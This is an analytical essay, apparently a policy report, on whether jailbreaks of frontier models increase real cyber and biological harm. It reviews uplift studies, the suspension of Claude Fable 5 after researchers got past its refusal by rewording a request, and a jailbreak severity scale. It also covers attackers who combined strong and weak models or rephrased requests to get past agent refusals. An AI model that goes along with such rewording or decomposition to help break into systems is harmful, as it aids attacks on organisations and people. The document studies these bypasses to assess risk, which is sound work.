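Some skill still helps, because an agent's performance depends on its scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and directs its steps. When the institute's specialists spent two weeks improving a cybersecurity scaffold, the same model's success rate rose by almost ten percentage points. An amateur couldn't do that in ten hours, but they might be able to download a scaffold that somebody else has built. Users can therefore benefit from specialists' skill without learning it themselves.

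Scaffolds may also matter less as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute found that on SWE-bench, a test made from real programming problems, the advantage of the best scaffolds over a basic one was largest in late 2024 and had shrunk by the institute's latest measurements in 2025. The institute couldn't tell whether this trend would last, because the test was becoming too easy and new scaffolds take time to develop.

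In software, the elicitation gap is probably closing for tasks with a clear goal and a quick way to check the result. The person with ten hours could get much more from a new agent than from an old chatbot, if they can get past its safeguards and give it access to the systems it needs. Attacks by people with little skill, which a later section covers, are a better test of this than benchmarks.

Physical tasks leave more for the user to do. An agent can plan an experiment and examine a photograph of the result, and by mid-2025 models were better than experts at some kinds of troubleshooting from images. But the user still has to do the experiment, notice when something looks wrong and photograph it. Feedback is also slow, because a mistake may not show until after days of work. Machines that do laboratory work could eventually take over some of these tasks, and Hong and colleagues warn against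 applying their results to people who have such machines.

### People with some training

The most dangerous uplift from a stronger model may go to people who already know part of what they need, so studies of novices may miss it. Novices have the most to learn, but a person with some training can ask more precise questions, recognise a wrong answer and put a good one into practice.

Hong and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for their results, that a model's high score on biology tests may overstate its value to a beginner. Experts wrote the questions in most of these tests, using technical terms that a novice might not know, so the score may instead indicate how useful the model is to an expert. Among their own participants, the researchers found no clear sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI. But they could check this only for the cell-growing task, and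 everyone in the trial was close to a novice.

Anthropic's tests support this more directly. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model performed scientific tasks at a level that matched the user's expertise. Users still needed considerable knowledge of both the science and AI to get the best scientific work from a model, and the quality of the results fell quickly when they steered it badly. In tests of Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried those errors into their plans.

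In tests of Mythos Preview, specialists working with the model built largely feasible attack scenarios, while biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence never produced a plan without critical flaws.

Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview, however, independently concluded that it helps most where the user knows least. One cautioned that this may be because people don't notice its errors outside their own field. The crop exercise avoids that problem, because independent experts graded the plans. Generalists mostly did better than specialists with Mythos 5. Specialists were slightly ahead with Mythos 5.1, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had a specialist. The generalists all had doctorates in biology, and each worked with an AI expert, so the exercise shows only that AI can replace specialist knowledge for someone who already has broad training.

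Both findings can be true, because the person whose score rises most doesn't necessarily gain the most ability to do harm. Suppose an attack works only if the plan scores at least 90. A novice who goes from 20 to 60 with AI gains 40 points and still fails. A trained person who goes from 70 to 95 gains only 25, but their attack now works. A trial that reports average improvement would show more uplift for the novice.

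This changes which attackers matter most but doesn't refute the third premise, because a fixed-skill attacker need not be a novice. A trained person whose skill stays the same may do more damage with each new model, while the person with ten hours gets no benefit in the laboratory. Trained people are far fewer and can already do more without AI, and both facts limit how much damage the model adds.

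The size of the effect for trained people doing physical work is still unknown. The trials at Active Site and Los Alamos recruited only novices, and the biologists in Anthropic's trials only produced written plans. The Active Site organiser, writing for METR, says researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the goal is something nobody has done before.

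## Whether the jailbreak gives anything the attacker could not get anyway

The fourth premise is that a jailbreak lets the attacker do more than they could without it. This is false for many harmful tasks, because a web search or a free model is enough. The premise is most likely to hold for the newest abilities of the strongest models, and only until free models catch up.

### Added damage and total damage

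People who argue about jailbreaks often confuse the damage a jailbreak adds with the total damage the attacker can do. In the earlier example where free tools improved, the added damage barely changed while the total almost quadrupled.

A company deciding how urgently to repair its safeguards cares how much damage the jailbreak adds to what the attacker could do anyway. A hospital or bank cares more about the total damage, because it suffers the same losses whichever model the intruder used.

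The added damage also depends on which alternatives to the jailbroken model are counted. Suppose two companies' models would each let a jailbreaker do 45 units of damage, and free tools would allow 35. If only one company repairs its safeguards, the attacker switches to the other model and does the same damage. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that jailbreaks of its own model add no damage, although repairing both models would reduce the damage by 10 units. This is realistic, since FAR.AI's tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found two leading models that an attacker could jailbreak for under $300 each. A baseline for judging jailbreaks as a whole should include only what people can do without jailbreaking any model.

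### How far free models lag behind

Much of what attackers could get anyway comes from open-weight models, because anyone can cheaply remove their safeguards. In its 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute used other organisations' data to put these models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and noted that the gap had narrowed over two years. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the security company's head, Katie Moussouris, predicted in June 2026 that many foreign and open-weight models would match Anthropic's strongest within months. This suggests a similar lag, though it is only a forecast.

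Even if the lag stays the same, jailbreaks may add more each year. Let *F*(*t*) be the ability of the best closed model in month *t*, and suppose it doubles every eight months, as the institute found for the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete alone. A free model that lags by *L* months then has the ability

*F*(*t* − *L*) = *F*(*t*) × 2^(−*L*/8)

In the table, ability is the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. A free model four months behind the best model has 71% of its ability, and one eight months behind has 50%. A jailbreak that doesn't reduce the best model's ability gives the attacker the remaining 29% or 50%.

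| | Best closed model | Free model, 4 months behind | Jailbreak adds | Free model, 8 months behind | Jailbreak adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 min | 42 min | 18 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| 16 months later | 240 min | 170 min | 70 min | 120 min | 120 min |

In this calculation, total ability and the amount a jailbreak adds both quadruple. For the added amount to stay at 30 minutes, free models' lag would have to fall from eight months to about a month and a half.

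Task length is only a proxy for damage. If each doubling in task length adds the same amount of damage, then an eight-month lag, which equals one doubling, always adds that amount, and the extra damage from jailbreaks stays flat while total damage rises. The institute's lag is also an overall figure, and the lag in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter.

The advantage an attacker gets from jailbreaking a model for any particular ability is temporary. If freely available models lag six months behind the best ones, a task that only a jailbroken model can do in January is within reach of a free one by July. Safeguards on the best models therefore delay attackers and give defenders time to prepare.

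### Misuse without a jailbreak

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures uplift as the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with a strong, safeguarded model, minus the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly.

One study found that most existing misuse tests are too easy to measure whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything they couldn't get anyway. An attacker can solve most of the tasks using web searches and open-weight models without safeguards. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions in HarmBench, a widely used test, most of the models in the study scored above 80% with a simple jailbreak, including relatively weak ones. A high attack success rate on such a test shows that safeguards failed, but the attacker may have gained nothing they couldn't get from a free model.

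The team therefore built a harder test. From 4,800 computer-generated candidates, they kept questions that safety-trained models refused, weak models usually got wrong, and several strong models answered the same way. Only 50 biology questions remained.

Even on these questions, attackers often didn't need a jailbreak. In 2024, Jones and colleagues described how people can misuse models without one by combining a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak model that doesn't. Brown and colleagues compared this approach with four published jailbreaks. The table shows the best result for each approach, as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

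| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best combination with a weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |

The best jailbreak never beat the best combination of models by more than seven percentage points, and for three of the seven models it did worse. The difference was largest for GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks well. A jailbreak of Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to add a great deal compared with a weak model alone, which did little better than guessing, but it adds almost nothing compared with combining models.

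This probably understates what a jailbreak can add today, because the researchers used older methods that are weaker than the newest jailbreaks and allowed only 12 requests to the strong model per question. But the best combinations mostly relied on a weak model that the researchers had trained for the purpose, which the person with ten hours probably couldn't do. Companies may be able to catch this kind of misuse by examining all of a user's requests together, and early tests of this looked promising.

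Attackers have also used ordinary questions in practice. Brown and colleagues cite the person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. The bomber asked ChatGPT separate questions, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, and did not ask it directly how to build a bomb.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 one of the world's most capable models went offline because of a dispute about what attackers could get without jailbreaking it. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. The company had repeatedly warned that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so its case for releasing Fable 5 depended on the safeguards.

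Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested those safeguards within days. Moussouris, who read their paper at Anthropic's request, writes that they used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code that they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied with a differently worded request. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts.

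*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts how the finding reached the government partly by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, including those of other companies.

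The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

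Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the government's account, given by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks said that a trusted partner had got past the barrier between the public model and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official adds that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed Mythos's level.

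A source close to Anthropic denies, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that the company refused to resolve the issue. The government may also have had reasons unrelated to Amazon's finding. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5's release. Semafor reported that officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, though the news site could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

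Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, because weaker models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* adds that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass.

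Many security specialists agreed. Moussouris argued that the successful requests were ordinary defensive ones, and that no company could block them without making its model worse at repairing software. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter against the controls, signed by dozens of experts. They wrote that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other models could reproduce what the researchers had shown. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper. If so, the other signatories could judge from their daily work what such models do, but not the details of this finding.

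The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier. The classifier's extra false alarms suggest that Moussouris was partly right that a repair would make the model less useful to defenders. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This finding is about how hard the safeguards are to get past, and doesn't independently confirm the comparison with weaker models.

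### What the comparison leaves open

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the jailbreak added nothing on the tasks Amazon tried, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak would add nothing on harder tasks. Amazon used known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find, so its test couldn't have shown whether the jailbreak gave access to anything only Fable 5 could do. Brown and colleagues had to exclude questions that weak models could answer for the same reason, since a strong model can't show an advantage on them. Settling the question would require trying the jailbreak on flaws that all the weaker models miss.

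The government and Anthropic were therefore partly arguing about different things. Officials worried about what a Mythos-class model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic described what this jailbreak had exposed. Anthropic has the better evidence on whether this jailbreak made attackers more dangerous, but officials could still reasonably worry that a better one would expose more.

Jassy's concern about all leading models is a concern about total damage, and the comparison with weaker models makes it more pressing. If much weaker models can produce the same exploit, attackers hardly need Fable 5 for it. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to infect a machine with ransomware in a demonstration. He concluded that the government should focus on making computer systems more secure instead of policing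 individual models.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of a common standard for judging jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

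| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | One vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
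| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or its finder keeps it confidential | It is already public |

Assessors add up the scores to get the level, except that a capability gain of zero always means CJS-0. They may not lower the result, but they may raise it if, for example, a narrow jailbreak reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software or the developer has no quick way to repair the safeguards. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a jailbreak that yields only an example found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

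An attacker's skill in hacking counts under capability gain, and their skill in jailbreaking counts under ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that yields professional-quality exploits but takes an expert prompter days to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease. A prompt that yields only textbook material would score low on capability gain, even if it scored high on ease because anyone could copy it.

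The person with ten hours lacks both skills, so they need a technique that is already public, works with little effort and produces output they can use without expert judgement. Anthropic accounts for the need for judgement by lowering the capability gain score when an attacker needs expertise to tell good outputs from bad ones. But it also lowers the score for help that is useful only to novices, so a jailbreak that let thousands of amateurs do what any professional can already do might score low on capability gain even though it could cause a lot of damage.

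A jailbreak's score can also rise without the attacker learning anything. Ease of weaponization is higher when the model carries out more of the attack, so a technique that still works on a more capable agent may score higher than it did on an old chatbot. Capability gain could also raise the score if the model has improved more than free tools have.

### A moving baseline

The same output can also be rated less serious as free tools improve. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the rating is serious in 2021 and zero today. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that an ability that is advanced today may later become a common part of defence.

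A rating of zero is reassuring for Log4Shell because defenders can detect the flaw as easily as attackers can. But the rating would also be zero if a free model let attackers find a flaw that most organisations had not yet repaired. Total damage could then be higher than ever, even though the jailbreak added none of it.

Anthropic uses the same baseline to decide what Fable 5 may do. It aims to let the model find only vulnerabilities that other widely available models can also find. It allows these because it believes defenders gain more from such discoveries than attackers do. As other models improve, Anthropic can therefore permit more. If its competitors followed the same rule, each new release would raise the baseline for the next, and total ability could grow without any single release appearing to add much. However, Anthropic also blocks the automatic writing of exploits and prohibits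 work on malware, even if other models could help with them.

### Who makes the comparison

Anthropic had a strong interest in the result of its comparison, because its most capable products were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If its account of Amazon's finding is right, the jailbreak that led to the suspension would rate at or near zero on the scale Anthropic then proposed. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the comparison wrong, but outsiders who haven't seen Amazon's paper can't repeat the exact test on the weaker models and can only run similar ones.

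Gleave and his co-authors write in AI Frontiers that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, gets no guarantee that developers will act on the jailbreaks it reports. Developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. A common scale would give both sides the same terms, but a developer that does its own scoring could still choose a generous baseline. To prevent this, an outside assessor would have to fix in advance which tools count toward the baseline.

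Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws, and calls the scale a significant step. Anthropic describes it as an early draft and expects any scoring method to be imperfect. A jailbreak's rating depends on what other tools are available, so assessors would have to revisit it whenever a better free model appeared.

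In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it rates them by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

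## Whether more help to attackers becomes more harm

The fifth premise is that defenders do not offset the extra help a stronger model gives an attacker. In real attacks, this has mostly been true when victims lacked basic protection, but mostly not when they had it.

### Attacks by people with limited skill

The clearest case ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how one attacker, or a very small group, used at least two commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker got in through administration pages that the owners had left open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords. Amazon's investigators saw no sign that the attacker exploited flaws in the firewalls' software.

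The attacker got into about 15 firewalls a day on average. AI models wrote the scanning scripts, the programs for sorting stolen data and the plans for each attack. AWS notes that so much custom software would normally point to a well-resourced development team. In several organisations the attacker then copied complete databases of login details and looked for backup servers, which criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

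AI did much less to help the attacker with difficult targets than to increase the number of break-ins. Amazon's investigators rate the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools, but could not repair a failed attack or improvise when a network differed from the model's plan. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against closed ports and up-to-date software. When a target was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one. The large number of break-ins is therefore weak evidence of what this person could do to any single organisation with good security.

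AWS doesn't report whether the attacker had to get past any safeguards, so the case is evidence about AI's help in general, not about what a jailbreak adds. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a case with better evidence about safeguards. An inexperienced attacker had copied coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI onto someone else's server. The server's owner noticed, saved the files and gave them to researchers at the security firm OALABS, who recovered over 1,000 sessions. The attacker typed vague instructions and left the agent to find weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. Across those sessions, Anthropic's agent raised nine policy violations and OpenAI's raised one, and the attacker could usually get past these by rewording the request.

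That attacker breached at least 14 companies. The researchers found no evidence that the attacker made money from the breaches, although the attacker had asked the agents how to profit from the stolen data and eventually got a list of suggestions. The agents had done most of the work of breaking in, but not of turning the stolen data into money.

A third attacker got further into some targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. At least four websites were breached through a previously undocumented flaw, using an exploit the activist had developed with Claude's help. The activist then combined the stolen material with tens of millions of rows from older data breaches and published a search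 engine where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic presents the case as one where AI turned a low-level activist into an advanced threat, but it doesn't assess the activist's own skill separately, so it is hard to know how much the model contributed to the depth of the intrusions.

The largest case became public in November 2026. The security company SOCRadar calls the operator BabidiGhost and considers them low-skilled. According to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn't* (2026), this person typed 1,801 plain-language orders in nine days to an agent whose refusals had been removed. The agent hit more than 50 targets and stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls. The operator had trouble even finding the files the agent produced.

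SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) then examined a second server and found a bigger operation. In four weeks the agent had taken over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a program for analysing company data. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) adds that the agent had targeted 19,979 servers, a success rate of about 5.5%. It puts the recorded bill for the model at about $27, or about 2.5 cents per captured server. SOCRadar found no sign that the agent had exploited a previously unknown flaw.

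Investigators disagree about whether an attacker's skill still matters. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, which draws on chat logs that attackers left behind, concludes that a user's existing skill largely determines how much harm they can do with AI. In one log, a person who understood little about programming got a model to build a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic. The person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, but couldn't fix the tool's faults and had to argue for each repair as the model increasingly resisted helping. Skilled users built highly effective platforms for break-ins, or pipelines that repeatedly found unknown flaws.

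Anthropic, by contrast, writes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Differences in targets explain much of the disagreement. A model can supply all the skill needed to attack any of the thousands of servers on the internet whose owners never installed years-old security fixes. The Amazon case suggests that attackers still had to contribute some skill against a well-run network, at least with the models of early 2026.

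### Whether harm has risen with each model generation

Good evidence for the fifth premise would be a series of attackers of similar skill, with the model each one used and the losses each one caused. None of these collections contains such a series. The counts of 600 firewalls in winter and 1,093 servers in autumn are not good evidence of a trend, because firewalls and data servers are different things and both totals depended on how many owners had left a particular weakness open.

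*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the closest thing to a time series. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scores each account's risk from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the attacker's intent, skill and evasiveness, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

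The median number of techniques attackers used stayed at 16, but their requests moved away from writing malicious programs in advance and towards work inside networks they had already entered. In the second half of the year, more people of low and middling skill made requests of this kind. An attacker's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of their score (0.28). Guru and colleagues conclude that these attackers are drifting towards the riskiest activities without having to become more skilled, which is close to the claim about fixed-skill attackers.

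But the score can rise without attackers doing more damage, because part of it reflects what the model could contribute, and it counts potential consequences as well as actual ones. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify and didn't compare them by model version. The result makes it plausible that harm rose over that year, but doesn't establish how much it rose or whether newer models were the cause.

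Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* instead follows one person, a low-skilled Russian speaker who had run a Telegram channel for American conspiracy believers since 2021, mostly by forwarding other people's posts and links. From September 2025 he used AI, including a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini, to write his posts, manage his servers, guess passwords and help plan a cryptocurrency fraud.

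His output rose a great deal, but his known gains were small. He cracked 29 website administrators' accounts, got into at least one company and emptied at least one person's cryptocurrency wallets. The main fraud collapsed before it earned anything meaningful. Trend Micro concludes that AI makes such operations larger but doesn't guarantee that they succeed on a large scale. But the case is only evidence about going from no AI to some AI, and nobody knows what the man earned before, so we can't tell from it how much more he would have gained with a better model.

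### Why published cases are a biased sample

Investigators learned about most of these attackers because the attackers were careless. Amazon's investigators found one attacker's plans unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. BabidiGhost and the Telegram fraudster also exposed their files, and the logs that Cisco Talos studied came from similar mistakes. People who make such mistakes are more likely to be unskilled, so amateurs probably account for a smaller share of AI-assisted attacks than of these cases.

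Publishers then choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. An amateur who spends ten hours with an agent and breaks into nothing will rarely appear in such a report, so the success rate across all attempts is probably much lower than the cases suggest. Security companies also sell products to counter the threats they write about.

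Other gaps make the problem look smaller than it is. An AI company can see misuse of its own models but not of an open-weight model on someone's private computer, and a careful attacker may never be found. The cases show that a person with little skill can now harm hundreds of organisations, but these gaps make them a poor basis for estimating how many people do so or how fast that number is growing.

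### More victims, worse harm and more attackers

Harm can grow because each attacker reaches more victims, each victim suffers more, or more people become able to attack. In the working formula, more victims per attacker and more attackers both raise the number of attempts, and worse harm per victim raises the gain from each attempt.

The evidence is strongest that each attacker can now reach more victims. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that a researcher watched one hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies in a couple of weeks. The AI bill would come to tens of dollars per company. The report doesn't establish that the hacker lacked skill. Together with the Amazon and BabidiGhost cases, though, it leaves little doubt that agents have removed much of the labour that used to limit how many organisations one person could attack.

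It is less clear that each victim suffers more. The activist's search engine is one case where they do, because stolen records do more damage when anyone can look up a neighbour in them. In another case in Anthropic's report, criminals who broke into one software provider took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. But in several of the most serious break-ins in the report, a person directed every step. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy and harm as separate matters. An agent that works alone makes an attack cheaper and faster, but the severity of the attack depends on many other factors.

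Whether more people now carry out attacks is the hardest question to answer. Anyone can download public frameworks that direct an agent through a whole attack. But a banned account could belong to a new criminal or to an existing one who has taken up AI, and the Telegram fraudster had been promoting dubious tokens for years before he used a model. The attacker who breached 14 companies is more likely to have been unable to do so without AI, because OALABS attributes much of the technical work to the agent.

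Cheaper attacks also change who gets attacked. Anthropic observes that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the potential payoff about the same, so targets that were not worth the trouble become worthwhile. Suppose there are 10 companies that would each yield $100,000, 100 that would yield $10,000 and 1,000 that would yield $1,000, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. A rational attacker tries only those where the expected takings exceed the cost of trying. The numbers are invented:

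| Cost per attempt | Targets worth attacking | Expected break-ins | Expected takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10 | 1 | $100,000 |
| $500 | 110 | 11 | $200,000 |
| $50 | 1,110 | 111 | $300,000 |

When the cost of an attack falls to a hundredth, the number of victims rises 111-fold but the amount stolen only triples, because the attacker had already gone after the most valuable targets. Counting break-ins would therefore greatly exaggerate the growth in stolen money. It might not exaggerate the growth in harm, since a small clinic that loses its patient records can suffer far more than the thief gains.

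### What defenders can absorb

Basic precautions would have stopped much of the campaign against the firewalls. AWS recommends keeping administration pages off the internet, changing common passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. These measures don't require advanced AI, and they work equally well whichever model the attacker uses. If attackers get in through an organisation's negligence, better models increase the harm mainly by making it easy to find every negligent organisation.

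Defenders can also use the same models. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) reports an FBI warning about an open-source program that criminals use to break into networks in under three hours. Security teams use tools of this kind to test their own systems. A defender who runs one first can fix a weakness before a criminal finds it, and has the advantage of knowing the network and being allowed to change it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 to defenders is based on the same idea. Its verification programme also lets approved security workers keep using its models for tasks that the safeguards would otherwise block.

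Guru and colleagues believe that capable AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will find flaws before they release their programs, but they expect a difficult transition. Their long-run view is reasonable because a developer can remove a flaw from all future copies of a program, after which an attacker has to find a new one. However, it is a forecast by employees of a company that sells such models, and finding flaws before release does little to protect the many old systems that nobody maintains.

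Attackers can also automate their response to a defence. A Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software, and rebuild the software until they couldn't. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise a tool, because the attacker had to write another. Anthropic warns that capable attackers may now replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them. This group was skilled, but an amateur could use the same method if someone packages it for download.

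Every software repair, or patch, changes a working system and can break it, so careful organisations test patches before installing them. When AI finds flaws faster, they have to either leave more flaws open or test less. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks, with no attacker involved. That update was meant to help the company's software detect attacks, not to repair a flaw, but a rushed patch can fail in the same way. Attackers' access to better models could therefore do damage even without an attack, if defenders break systems in their hurry to prepare.

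### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the time strong safeguards give defenders between when a leading model gains a dangerous ability and when attackers can get the same ability without bypassing those safeguards. If free models lag the leading model by *L* months and defenders need *D* months to find and repair flaws and install the fixes, attackers can exploit those flaws for *D* − *L* months, or not at all if *D* is smaller than *L*. With a six-month lag, an organisation that needs nine months is exposed for three, while one that needs four finishes before attackers get the ability.

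The value of the buffer therefore depends on how defenders use it. The insurer in the BabidiGhost case was running a version of Metabase with a flaw that had been public since 2023. No plausible delay in the spread of AI abilities would have helped a company that had left a known flaw unpatched for about three years. Six months could make a great difference for organisations that install patches promptly, or for flaws that nobody has found yet.

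Strong jailbreaks shorten the buffer for attackers who have them, and stealing the model would too. Anthropic describes a criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, partly to gain access to an unreleased version of Claude. Every attempt to reach that version failed, but the criminal did steal customers' access keys to existing models.

The same report gives some evidence that the buffer has worked so far. It covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and all the cyberattacks in it used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. However, the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of those nine months, partly because it was suspended in June. Attackers may also not have needed it, given what they achieved with weaker models, and the report would not include misuse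 that went undetected.

### Forecasts of harm from biology

Nobody can count deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks to see whether they rise with each model, so researchers have asked people to forecast them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey tied its questions to Active Site's laboratory trial, in which AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

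Forecasters estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause a disease outbreak, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. They also gave estimates for different possible results of repeating the trial with newer models. If 5% of novices with AI succeeded, the median forecast was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded, compared with 5% of those who had only the internet, it was 0.7%. If half succeeded, it was 1.3%. A fivefold increase in the success rate therefore went with roughly a doubling of the predicted risk.

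This looks as though most of the uplift disappears before it becomes harm, but there is another way to read the figures. They lie close to a straight line:

risk ≈ 0.19% + 0.022% × (percentage of novices who succeed)

On this line, 0.19 percentage points of the risk would remain even if no novice succeeded. That part could come from laboratory accidents, states and trained biologists, which help for novices hardly affects. The rest grows fivefold, from 0.11 to 0.56 points, as the novices' success rate also grows fivefold, from 5% to 25%. The total grows by a smaller factor because much of the initial risk has nothing to do with novices. Three rounded medians can't prove that the forecasters reasoned this way, but their answers can be explained without assuming that any defence absorbs the extra help.

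The answers also don't isolate the effect of helping novices alone, because in a world where a quarter of novices succeed, AI would probably be helping trained people more as well. The forecasters also disagreed widely at first. A quarter of them put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. When Parry and colleagues told them how little AI had helped in the trial, the median estimate among the 65 who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. They now expect only 11% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial is repeated in 2030. However, forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast models improve on benchmarks.

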